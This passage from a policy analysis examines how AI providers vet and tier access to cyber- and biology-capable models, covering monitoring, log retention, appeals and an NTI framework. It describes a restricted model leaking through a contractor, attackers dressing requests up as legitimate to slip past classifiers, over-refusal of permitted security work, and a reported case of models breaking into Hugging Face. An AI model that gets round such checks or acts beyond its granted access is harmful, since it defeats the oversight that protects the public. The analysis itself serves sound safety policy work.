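Finally, the provider monitors behaviour over time for repeated flags or a drift away from the stated research. Feldman and colleagues want a person to review the evidence before the provider suspends anyone.

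Accumulating signals helps a provider tell abusers from honest users, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that one of 1,000 approved accounts belongs to an abuser, and that a monthly check flags 90% of abusers and 1% of honest users. In an average month, it flags about ten honest accounts and 0.9 abusive ones, so only 8% of flagged accounts belong to abusers. If the provider waits for flags in two separate months, and the errors are independent, about 0.1 honest accounts and 0.81 abusive ones qualify, and the share rises to 89%. But the errors probably aren't independent, because a vaccine researcher or a malware analyst does alarming work every month and might get flagged every time. The reviewer therefore needs to know the user's declared purpose as well as the number of flags.

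The proposal's main strength is that it assigns judgments to those with the relevant knowledge. A university, unlike an AI company, knows whether someone works in its virology department. Anthropic's cyber programme already divides the work this way. Anthropic verifies the organisation and the applicant, and the employer attests to background checks on the rest of the team.

An institution may vet its researchers carelessly, because it gains from their access and loses nothing unless one of them is caught misusing it. If the penalty is severe enough to prevent that, the institution may refuse anyone unusual. Feldman and colleagues cite the US Federal Select Agent Program, which governs laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, as a precedent for leaving daily access decisions to institutions. In that programme, however, the federal government also carries out a security risk assessment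 of individuals, and the voluntary version of their proposal includes no such assessment.

They acknowledge that a state could set up a front institution, that a patient insider could stay below the thresholds, and that anyone using an open-weight model could bypass the whole arrangement. They predict that the arrangement would cause researchers little friction, but they didn't run a trial.

### Monitoring approved users without exposing their secrets

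Approved users need closer monitoring than others because the provider has removed some of the controls that would have stopped misuse. But they also tend to have the most sensitive data. A bank's security team might paste in details of a weakness it hasn't yet fixed, and a copy of that conversation on someone else's server would be a valuable target.

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its most capable models also applies to customers who previously had zero data retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the company wants to catch, for example, an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one works. By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the retained conversations. When its automated systems flag one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log they can't alter records each access.

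Many customers still objected. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned companies that using these models would void a negotiated zero-retention agreement for that traffic. According to CX Today's *Fable 5's Double Exposure*, Anthropic can keep flagged interactions for up to two years, and Microsoft reportedly restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the terms.

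Both companies responded with systems that let customers hold their own logs. Anthropic designed its system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with more than 100 customers. It lets customers keep the logs under their own encryption keys. If a customer chooses fully automated review, alerts go to the customer's staff and no Anthropic employee needs to read anything. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026.

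OpenAI's version is called Private Safety Processing. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity. OpenAI can use this information to decide whether to restrict the account. A customer who disagrees can share the underlying conversation as part of an appeal. OpenAI now generally requires this system for API projects that combine GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention.

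| Arrangement | Where the logs are | Who sees an alert | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's standard retention | With Anthropic or the cloud reseller | Anthropic's approved reviewers | Customers must trust another company with their secrets |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with fully automated review | In the customer's cloud account | The customer | A dishonest customer receives the warning about itself |
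| Private Safety Processing | On the customer's systems, or encrypted on OpenAI's | The customer in full, OpenAI in outline | OpenAI must act on little evidence unless the customer shares more |

Sending alerts to the customer works well if a thief or rogue employee is misusing its account, because the customer wants to stop them too. It fails if the customer's management is behind the misuse. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain what happens when a customer ignores an alert. Anthropic may consider this unlikely, since the customers involved in the design were mostly large, regulated companies, but the same arrangement would be a poor choice for a small, unknown testing firm. Small firms might also struggle to staff the alert queue, which is the customer's responsibility according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

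Anthropic requires data retention for everyone in its cyber programme, with one exception. Organisations that already have a retention exemption for its most capable models can use the programme for internal work with zero retention. They can therefore have both weaker cyber safeguards and no stored logs. Anthropic must then rely on checks of single requests and on the customer's discipline, so this combination should be rare and temporary. OpenAI was more cautious in April 2026. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warned that the company's more permissive models might come with limits on zero retention, particularly when customers reach them through another company's platform.

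### Resale bans and named users

Vetting is much less effective if approved customers can pass their access to people the provider has not checked. OpenAI bans members of Daybreak from reselling access, routing other people's requests through it or building it into a product for customers. It directs companies that want to serve outsiders to a separate partner programme.

Anthropic also limits approval to internal use by default, but accepts separate applications for two kinds of external work. In a managed service, the security firm's staff run the model and review the results, and the client receives only the finished work. In a constrained product, clients use a defensive tool but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products whose customers can prompt the model. The firm must get approval for each service and name a company officer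 who takes responsibility for it.

These rules let a vetted firm help clients who could not pass the vetting themselves, such as a small hospital that needs a security test. The rules also depend on the firm to check that each client owns the systems it wants tested.

Limits on the number of users serve a similar purpose. Anthropic allows up to 75 approved users for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access, including administrators. All of them must belong to the team named in the application. If an organisation exceeds its limit on the API console, all its workspaces lose the special access until it removes someone. Defense Access has no default limit, and on Anthropic's Team plan it automatically applies to every user, including people who do no security work.

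OpenAI leaves Daybreak off after approval until an administrator enables it for particular people or projects. In Codex, OpenAI's coding app, an approved user must also switch it on before making a request. This is a sensible default because an employee who forgets about the setting keeps the ordinary safeguards, and a credential leaked from a project without Daybreak gives a thief no extra access.

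### How vetted access has leaked

The best-documented failure so far involved an insider. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in April that a group of outsiders had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model, partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group had reportedly used the model continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access at the time of the report. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems.

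An identity check on the contractor would probably have found nothing wrong, since the contractor did work for the supplier. The failure came later, when people Anthropic had never approved used a system that someone else was allowed to access. Restricting access to named users, or sending alerts about unfamiliar devices, would have been more relevant than a stricter identity check.

Stolen accounts are another problem. Anthropic reports that some of the misuse it saw in the months before September 2026 involved stolen or misappropriated credentials from business customers. The company struggled to detect these cases without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. Yubico (2026), which makes hardware keys, describes a criminal trade in creating, testing and reselling compromised accounts. It claims that hardware keys fundamentally change the economics of this trade, but this needs independent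 support because Yubico profits from the hardware-key rule.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI states on its programme pages how many approved accounts it has suspended for misuse. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether vetting keeps attackers out or monitoring misses the ones who get in.

### Refusals, withdrawals and appeals

Vetting can also fail by rejecting or removing honest users. In August 2026, several people complained on OpenAI's community forum that their Daybreak Blue access had disappeared. The first user in the thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) had held approved access for more than a month before losing it without warning. Support staff blamed a technical issue and told the user to apply again. The new application came back as ineligible, and staff said they could neither restore the earlier approval nor change the result.

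OpenAI has since explained that it corrected a fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts. It apologised for what it called its own error, but it still requires those users to reapply and doesn't guarantee approval. The fault may have let in people who didn't qualify, which would give OpenAI a reason to check them again, or it may have affected people who did qualify. The users couldn't find out which applied to them.

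Other users complain that OpenAI doesn't give reasons for its decisions. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a user who had passed Persona's identity check still saw a message that the identity "couldn't be verified or your account is ineligible". Those are different problems, and the user can fix only some of them. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a user lost access in July because a paid plan had lapsed. OpenAI's email told the user to contact support about errors, but support said it couldn't override the result. These few complaints come from people with a reason to complain, so they don't show how often the process goes wrong. But OpenAI's help page confirms that support staff can't override a verification decision or discuss the checks behind it.

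In April, OpenAI said it wanted "clear, objective criteria" so that it wouldn't decide arbitrarily who gets access. OpenUK, a British organisation that promotes open technology, describes approval as discretionary, which fits poorly with that aim. An automated check can be objective in the sense that it treats identical applicants the same way, but still leave rejected applicants unable to understand or contest the decision.

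Anthropic offers somewhat more help. People who fail its identity check can try again with a better photo or another document, then ask staff to review the case. Users with banned accounts can appeal. Applicants rejected by the cyber programme can reapply after seven days with stronger evidence. However, Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

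Providers have good reason to keep some details secret, because an attacker who learns which signal gave them away can avoid it next time. That justifies hiding the signal but not the general type of problem. A provider could safely tell applicants whether the problem is an unreadable document, an unsupported region, a lapsed plan, an account security setting or a concern about misuse. It could also let staff who didn't make the original decision review any case involving a concern about misuse.

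How a provider withdraws access should depend on the cause. If someone appears to have stolen an account, the provider should suspend it at once and explain afterwards, since this also protects the real owner. If a plan has lapsed or a key has expired, a warning and a short grace period would do little harm. If the provider made a mistake, it should restore the earlier approval unless it has specific evidence against the user.

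Appeals would matter even more under the shared exclusion lists that Feldman and colleagues propose, where a user banned by one provider would appear on a register open to the others. The list would stop an abuser from moving to a competitor, but it would also spread one provider's error to the other providers. Feldman and colleagues leave the design of appeals to whoever implements the system. A provider shouldn't add anyone to a shared list until a person has reviewed the case and the accused has had a chance to respond.

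### Independent researchers, small firms and poorer countries

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lets individuals apply for the tiers that permit authorised attacks. An independent researcher with dozens of credited vulnerabilities can't apply for Red Team Access, while a testing firm can offer one recent credit as proof of its work. The firm must also meet security conditions, such as background checks, that a person working alone may find hard to satisfy. A company also usually has more to lose from a scandal. These are reasons to ask individuals for more evidence or give them less access at first, but they don't justify ignoring a public record that is hard to fake.

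Small firms can apply, but the evidence is harder for them to provide. They need certified staff, a year of registration and a client willing to let them share a redacted document. A new firm would have to wait a year even if its founders were experienced testers.

People in poorer countries face additional obstacles. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Individuals need a paid plan and a hardware key, whose price takes a larger share of a lower income. In September 2026, Yubico extended its discounted keys for OpenAI users to ten more countries, including Egypt, Malaysia and Mexico, but none in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa. Users without the discount can still buy any compatible key. In *Restricted Access to Advanced AI Models Raises Governance and Equity Concerns* (2026), the Digital Rights Foundation, a Pakistani rights group, asks who gets to define a "legitimate" user and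 how researchers outside Western institutions will get fair treatment. The group was responding to GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model that OpenAI offered only to selected users.

Requirements that cost money may also be a poor way to distinguish attackers from honest users. A criminal who expects to profit from the access can pay for a plan, buy a key and register a company, while a student may be unable to do any of these. Each requirement therefore needs its own justification. A hardware key is justified because it protects any approved account from theft. Requiring a company to have existed for a minimum time is harder to justify if applicants have other strong evidence of legitimacy.

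Privacy concerns can deter people too. Anthropic says that Persona holds the ID images, and that Anthropic can view them when needed but doesn't use them to train models. Anthropic will still disclose identity data when the law requires it. A researcher who studies spyware used by their own government might reasonably decline to create such a record.

The case for requiring applicants to have an institutional affiliation is stronger in biology than in cybersecurity. Feldman and colleagues argue that a biological design has little practical effect until someone tests it in a laboratory, so most serious users already belong to an institution or work with one. A security researcher needs only a computer, and Anthropic includes bug bounty hunters and open-source maintainers among the intended users of its lowest tier.

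Most remedies offered so far provide money or services. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in usage credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers secure their software. OpenAI reported in April that it had reached more than 1,000 open-source projects with free security scanning. According to OpenUK, OpenAI's Patch the Planet scheme pays researchers to turn findings into finished fixes, and more than 30 projects have signed up. These programmes can protect a great deal of software that both rich and poor people depend on, but the provider or the grant recipient, rather than the excluded researcher, chooses what to investigate.

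Sponsorship comes closer to solving the problem. Under the *Know Your Scientist* proposal, an institution could vouch for a visiting scholar or an independent researcher and take responsibility for supervising them. The proposal would also treat an institution's refusal to sponsor someone as a sign of risk. That seems unfair, since a university might refuse because its lawyers are nervous or it has never met the applicant. Providers could avoid some of this unfairness by also accepting sponsors such as national cyber emergency teams, bug bounty platforms and established open-source foundations, many of which already know the applicants.

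A provider could also let individuals earn more access gradually. A researcher with a verified identity and a public record might start with a small usage limit, full data retention and a workspace that can't reach outside systems. If several months of monitored work matched the stated purpose, the provider could raise the limit. An attacker could behave well for those months too, but the delay would slow him down, and he would have to attempt the misuse under his own name.

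## Building access tiers for cybersecurity work

OpenAI and Anthropic run the two most developed access programmes for security work, and both now separate defensive work from authorised attacks. OpenAI began by verifying individuals and added stricter levels as its models improved. Anthropic first gave its strongest model to about fifty organisations it had picked, and later let others apply for it.

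### OpenAI's path to Daybreak Blue and Red

In February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, with automated monitors for suspicious cyber activity. When a monitor flagged a request, OpenAI could pass it to an older model. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot that let people who verified their identity do higher-risk security work with fewer interruptions. Teams that wanted a more permissive model could express interest in an invitation-only programme.

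In April, OpenAI began offering GPT-5.4-Cyber to a limited group of vetted vendors, organisations and researchers. OpenAI had fine-tuned this version of GPT-5.4 to refuse less security work and to analyse compiled software without the source code. Until then, most approved users had received an ordinary model with looser screening.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) illustrates the access levels with a known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. When a user asked for a working exploit, ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered detection tools instead. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on. When the user then asked to run the exploit against a live website, GPT-5.5 with trusted access refused, while GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack and tested it on the local server. Approved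 defenders could prove that a flaw was real, but needed GPT-5.5-Cyber to attack a running system.

OpenAI reorganised these levels in August (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Daybreak Blue gave defenders general-purpose models without the usual cyber classifiers, and Daybreak Red added models trained for security work, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber. By September, 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026).

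### Fable, Mythos and Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but didn't plan to release it generally because it was so good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic wanted them to fix important software before attackers had comparable models.

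Other security teams could apply to the original Cyber Verification Program, which covered only the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes a single level of access, under which approval lifted the blocks on high-risk dual uses, such as exploiting vulnerabilities, but not on prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware. In a September email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic told one customer that basic penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounty work had all become available together. A team that only needed to confirm reported flaws therefore also got help with offensive tools.

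While expanding Glasswing, Anthropic wrote that no developer it knew of had safeguards strong and precise enough to release such a model to everyone. In June it tried to solve this by releasing Fable 5 to everyone with strict classifiers and giving Glasswing members Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the cyber safeguards lifted. In Anthropic's evaluations, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks, though nobody in those evaluations tried to evade the classifiers. Anthropic used the same arrangement for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, as TechSpot reported.

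A model called Mythos can still have safeguards. Anthropic planned a version for biologists that would keep the cyber safeguards and lift the biological ones. Since October, customers in the lowest cyber tier have also been able to use Mythos, but with more blocks than customers in the higher tiers.

Anthropic merged the two programmes on 6 October and introduced the three tiers (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Existing Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access, the least restricted tier. Anthropic picked many of them because they maintain critical software, but it now tells new applicants that operating critical infrastructure doesn't by itself qualify them for that tier. A new applicant could therefore do the same work as a Glasswing member and get only Defense Access.

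Some evidence suggests that restricted access helped defenders. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. The figure comes from a survey of partners and doesn't show how many of the flaws they fixed, or how many they would have found with a publicly available model.

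| Tier | What it unlocks | Who may apply | User limit | Still prohibited | Serving customers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daybreak Blue | Vulnerability triage, malware analysis, incident response, patch validation | Individuals and organisations | None listed | Malicious or unauthorised attacks | Only through a separate partner programme |
| Daybreak Red | Advanced security assessments, controlled vulnerability research | Organisations | None listed | As for Blue | As for Blue |
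| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, vulnerability triage and validation | Individuals and organisations | None by default | Mass destruction of data or devices, denial of service, physical damage, extortion, election interference, stated malicious intent | Managed services and constrained products, with separate approval |
| Red Team Access | Penetration testing, exploit development, offensive tools | Organisations | 75 | As for Defense | Managed services, with separate approval |
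| Specialized Access | Attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | 25 | As for Defense | As for Red Team |

OpenAI's rule mostly depends on permission, so the same attack can be allowed on one network and forbidden on another. Anthropic also bans some techniques outright, which blocks some legitimate tests. For example, a bank might ask a tester to check whether its website can survive a denial-of-service attack, which floods the site with traffic. Anthropic's rule is easier to enforce because a classifier can detect a technique more easily than it can confirm permission.

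### A separate model or a looser filter

Blue removes classifiers but leaves the model's trained refusals in place. To show how much this matters, OpenAI tested how often its models completed advanced cyber requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack, bypassing a login, or gaining higher privileges on a computer.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
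| GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Switching off the classifiers raised the completion rate by half a percentage point on requests that ordinary Sol hadn't completed. For this kind of work, the trained refusals were almost the whole obstacle. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* notes that many defenders had faced high refusal rates on leading models.

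OpenAI wrote the test itself and filled it with requests meant for Red, so the result doesn't show that Blue is useless and gives little information about malware analysis or incident response. The test also doesn't measure harm prevented, since a model that completes 95.0% of advanced requests would be as useful to someone with a stolen account as to an authorised tester.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a Mac program that gets around the system's password prompts and decrypts the cookies stored by the Chrome browser. A security tester might need this to show a client what an intruder could take, but a criminal can also use stolen cookies to get into someone's accounts. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered the request, and the other three configurations refused. The request didn't mention a client or permission, or otherwise indicate whether the user was a tester or a criminal, so the safety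 of the answer depended on how well OpenAI had vetted and secured the account.

Completion rates are also a poor measure of ability. On ExploitBench, where an agent must turn a flaw in Chrome's code engine into a full exploit, Sol with Blue did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber under the standard limit on turns. So the model that completed 2.0% of advanced requests could still build a sophisticated exploit in a benchmark. The benchmark may have looked more like legitimate research than those requests did. If so, Blue's boundary depends partly on how a task looks, and attackers can learn to make their requests look legitimate.

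A looser filter is cheap and quick to change. The provider trains and tests only one model, and approved customers keep all its general abilities. Loosening the filter works well if classifiers cause most of the wrongful refusals, as they did for the closed models in *CyberDualEval*. Anthropic has built its tiers mainly by adjusting safeguards on shared models. Its programme page gives no completion rates by tier, so applicants can't tell how often the model will still refuse permitted work.

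A separate model can remove trained refusals too, but the provider has to train, test and update it. It may also be worse at some tasks. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored lower than Sol on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities. OpenAI attributes the lower score to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter, less detailed reports.

A separate model creates a further problem if it is also more capable. In May, OpenAI said GPT-5.5-Cyber differed from GPT-5.5 mainly in being more permissive. It trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to be better at finding unknown flaws and building exploits as well. A customer who only wants fewer refusals must now qualify for a stronger attack tool, and a misused account could do more damage. A provider could reduce this problem by offering a permissive version of its general model without the extra training.

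OpenAI trained an adjustable refusal boundary into GPT-6 Astra for flagged users. A provider could also use the same method to make a model more permissive for approved users, but it would then have to stop attackers from imitating whatever signal marks a user as approved.

### Why new models reach the lower tier later

Approved defenders don't always get looser safeguards on the best model. According to OpenAI, Blue reduces refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, among others. GPT-6 Astra normally keeps its standard safeguards in Blue, and the GPT-6.2 models always do. Red reduces refusals on all of these models. A Blue user with a difficult task must choose between an older model that refuses less and a newer one that may refuse the task.

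OpenAI's help page doesn't explain the difference, but it includes an exception. A Blue user gets reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra if their organisation also has Red approval. The model and the user's own tier are the same with or without that approval, so the organisation's approval causes the reduced refusals.

This fits the earlier inequality for loosening a setting. An abuser could do more harm with a stronger model, and Axios reported that OpenAI delayed Astra in August after the model showed critical hacking abilities in testing. Blue is also open to individuals and requires less evidence, so it probably admits a larger share of abusers than Red. A provider might reasonably accept that share on an older model but not on a new one.

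The risk from a given model also falls as open-weight models catch up, so a delay of several months for the lower tier is defensible if the provider uses it to test the model and watch for substitutes. OpenAI should publish the conditions for ending the delay. Otherwise, Blue users can't plan and may face a new wait with every release.

Anthropic instead includes its newest Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models in every tier, and the tier determines which requests the safeguards block. A hospital's security team can use the strongest model to analyse malware as soon as the team joins the programme. But the classifiers must then reliably distinguish requests to confirm a flaw from requests to exploit it, on a model that is very good at both. *CyberDualEval* found that earlier safeguards often made this distinction badly.

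### Granting access to people, projects or requests

A provider also has to decide what an approval applies to. Approving named people makes it clear who is responsible. This works well for staff who use a chat or coding app, but less well for automated systems, because a program that scans code every night has no single user.

Granting access by project solves that problem and keeps security work separate from customer traffic. Both companies let API customers enable access for chosen projects or workspaces, but not for the default one, where unrelated work is likely to end up. The weakness is that everyone with the project's credentials gets the same permissions.

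Setting access per request is the narrowest option. In OpenAI's API, a developer can specify both the model and the Daybreak tier in each request, so that the loosened safeguards apply only where a task needs them. But an agent may send thousands of requests during one task, so many developers will set the option once in their code and forget it, which in practice applies the tier to the whole project.

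A setting like this also has to behave the same way across models and products. On GPT-6.1 Terra, leaving out the Daybreak option gives standard safeguards, but some older models keep their previous behaviour in products that have no switch. An approved developer could therefore wrongly assume that reduced refusals are off.

Leaving access off by default keeps approved users blocked until someone changes the setting. Both companies' help pages include advice for approved customers who still get refusals. Anthropic turns access on automatically for its individual plans, which makes sense because a freelancer has no administrator. Automatic access for everyone on its Team plan is harder to justify, since Anthropic recommends that staff who do no security work have no special access.

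Whatever the default, an agent that refuses less should usually have tighter limits on what it can access. OpenAI acknowledges that reducing safeguards makes the model more likely to misbehave on its own, as well as raising the risk of misuse. In August, after its models had broken into Hugging Face, it urged Daybreak customers to stop giving its coding agent full access to their computers. It recommended a mode that reviews risky actions before they happen, and told customers to isolate security work from production systems and the open internet. These limits matter most in Red, where the model will write a working attack and may be able to run it.

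### Internal use or products for customers

Both companies restrict approved access to internal use unless the customer gets further permission. Anthropic argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can steer the model. Users have much less control over a product that returns only a patch or an alert. In August, Anthropic let its code-scanning product, Claude Security, run on Mythos 5. Customers receive a description of each flaw, a severity rating and a suggested fix, but they can't ask Mythos for an exploit.

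That design doesn't remove all the risk, because anyone who reads a description of a flaw also learns where to attack. If someone scans open-source code that thousands of companies use, they could exploit a flaw they find before those companies install a fix. Anthropic presents the product as a way for customers to scan code they own, so checking ownership matters even when the user never prompts the model.

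OpenAI relies on partners to reach customers. Axios reports that companies such as Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cisco can build the Daybreak models into products and services. In September, OpenAI counted more than 35 such partners.

The drawback of access tiers is that AI companies gain influence over competition between security firms. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also compete on access to models. A start-up that can't become a partner may have to sell a product built on a weaker model. Published requirements for each type of product would give start-ups a fairer chance than private negotiations.

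### Where a bug-bounty hunter and a testing firm get stuck

A bug-bounty hunter who works alone looks for flaws in company websites. She follows published rules on which sites she may test, and the companies pay her for valid reports.

At Anthropic she can apply for Defense Access, and because Anthropic counts independent bounty work as internal use, she doesn't need a second approval. On Pro, the cheapest paid plan, she must buy usage credits to use Mythos. She can then ask it to help confirm a suspected flaw. Defense Access doesn't cover developing a working exploit, which the company running the bounty may want as proof of how serious the flaw is. That requires Red Team Access, and individuals can't apply for it. The old programme had a single level, which lifted blocks on exploitation but only for Opus and Sonnet. The new entry tier offers stronger models for a narrower range of work.

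At OpenAI, she can apply for Blue. Judging by the React example from May, she could get an exploit for a known flaw and run it on her own test server. She probably couldn't get the model to try it on the company's live site, even if the bounty rules permit that. She can't apply for Red, although OpenAI says some individuals have it as an exception.

A bounty platform can't easily share its access with her either, because both companies' rules exclude outsiders. HackerOne runs bounty programmes for other companies, but when it joined Glasswing, it could use the model only to secure its own systems and products, ChannelLife reported.

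The bounty rules already list the permitted targets, so a provider could confirm the list with the company, run her agent in a workspace that can reach only those sites, and allow exploit testing there. OpenAI already offers customers permission profiles that restrict what an agent may do. For exploit testing, the provider would have to control the restrictions itself, because an attacker would otherwise remove them.

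A penetration-testing firm with twelve certified staff would need an Enterprise or API account with Anthropic, because the Team plan includes only Defense Access.

Approval for internal use lets the firm attack only its own systems, which is of little use to a business that tests other people's. It must apply again to offer a managed service, and Anthropic takes about a week to decide. If the firm applies for that approval and Red Team Access one after the other, it must wait at least three weeks to use the model for paid attack work, even if Anthropic meets its two-week target for Red Team Access.

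The firm still can't use the model for the bank's denial-of-service test, which no tier allows. If a power company hires it to attack the systems that control the grid, the firm may need Specialized Access, which requires it to explain which tasks it can't do with Red Team Access.

At OpenAI, the firm can apply for Red, which includes GPT-5.6-Cyber and reduced refusals on the newest general models, but it needs separate approval for the stronger GPT-6 Cyber. The bigger difficulty is that OpenAI's rules are unclear about whether the firm can do its normal job. One answer on the help page allows customers to test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission. Another bars them from using Daybreak for their customers and refers them to the partner programme. A tester who attacks a client's network with the client's permission seems to fit both answers.

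The firm should ask OpenAI for a written answer before promising a client anything. OpenAI could resolve the problem for everyone by adopting Anthropic's distinction between a service that the firm's staff run and a product that clients operate.

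## Building access tiers for biology research

The cyber tiers depend heavily on permission. A bank can agree to an attack on its own network, and a tester can then attack it as a criminal would without wronging anyone. Nobody can give that permission on behalf of everyone a pathogen might infect. The damage is also harder to reverse, because a spreading pathogen can't be patched like software. *H* in the earlier inequality for loosening a setting is therefore much larger for the worst biological misuse, so the provider can accept far fewer abusers among the people it approves.

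Harmless and harmful research can also look alike for a long time. Anthropic points out that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and that the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic components of snake venom. A provider that sees only part of such a project can't tell whether its goal is harmful.

One advantage in biology is that laboratories working with dangerous material usually have a biosafety officer or committee to review experiments before they start. According to Carter and Butchello's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), companies that sell synthetic DNA often ask for a biosafety officer's signed approval when an order resembles part of a pathogen or toxin. An AI provider could ask for the same document, which is more informative than a certificate of competence because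 it covers a particular project. This wouldn't stop everyone, because a committee may not have considered what an AI model adds to an experiment, and a government that runs a weapons programme can sign its own approvals.

Most biologists also need only a small part of what providers block. Anthropic's Fable models divert many questions about both drug design and virology, but a chemist working on a cancer drug may have no use for virology. Suppose a provider approves 1,000 laboratories, 50 of which study dangerous viruses. If approval lifts every biology block, someone who steals any of the 1,000 accounts can get help with virology. If the provider approves each subject separately, only the accounts of those 50 laboratories provide that help, and no laboratory loses anything it needs.

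### NTI's framework for grading tools and users

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published Carter and Butchello's framework in January 2026. The framework covers biological AI tools, meaning models trained on biological data to make predictions or designs, rather than general chatbots. The developer grades the tool's risk, decides whether to release the whole model or offer it through an API, and then checks whether each user meets the conditions for that risk level and type of release.

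A developer grades a tool by how far someone could misuse it. Carter and Butchello list misuse scenarios for eight kinds of tool, adapted from an index by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe. Three other features can also raise the grade: training or testing on new experimental data that isn't public, an ability to produce working designs unlike anything in nature, and an ability to work across many different organisms. There is no formula for combining these factors, so two careful developers could grade the same tool differently. Carter and Butchello would prefer biosecurity experts to take part, but acknowledge that many developers can't get such help.

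| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of protein or genome sequences, not tested in a laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one virus used in gene therapy | Legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
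| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

Above the lowest level, the conditions for API access are easier to meet than those for a download, because the developer can monitor use and keep the safeguards in place.

The checks build on each other. To count as identifiable and legitimate, a user needs a working email address or phone number and a link to a relevant institution or group. If the tier also requires a reason for access, the developer confirms the user's identity more firmly, for example with a video call or government ID, and looks for evidence that the user belongs to the scientific community, such as publications. If the tier requires a specific project, the developer also examines project plans and funding documents or contacts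 a colleague who knows about the work.

### Testing the framework on two tools

Anyone can use the hosted version of the general sequence model at level 2, including a school student or a scientist between jobs, so the framework places no burden on them. A researcher who wants to download the model mainly needs to show an affiliation, which is a small burden.

The check is also a small obstacle. A malicious student with a university email address would probably pass, and could then train the model on pathogen data until it resembled a higher-level tool. The licence would forbid him from sharing it with unverified people, but after one breach the developer couldn't recall the copies. Carter and Butchello expect developers to revise their grading methods as technology advances, but a higher grade is of little use once people have downloaded the model. If others could easily extend a level 2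 tool, the developer should grade what it could do after further training as well as what it can do on release.

The level 4 tool is trained on high-risk pathogens. A vaccine researcher at a well-known university could get API access by showing identification, a publication record and a plausible reason. To download the model, she would also need to document her project. These demands seem reasonable, since she probably has the documents already.

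But a malicious insider at the same university could also meet the conditions for API access without anyone having to examine his project. The developer would then depend on monitoring to catch him, and Carter and Butchello describe many of the available monitoring methods as underdeveloped. Even at level 4, their checks are lighter than those that DNA companies apply to worrying orders. Some difference is reasonable because software doesn't supply physical material, and an attacker would still have to get his design made. For the most dangerous tools, though, a developer should ask for project documents and a biosafety officer's approval even when it keeps the model on its own servers.

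A new laboratory in a poor country might have a legitimate project but few publications and no famous institution behind it. The framework lets a reviewer accept a reasonable explanation in place of these credentials, and one of the experts interviewed for it wanted people rather than automated checks to make these decisions. Human review takes staff time, which small academic developers often can't provide for years. Carter and Butchello therefore favour shared platforms that would host many tools and handle the checks.

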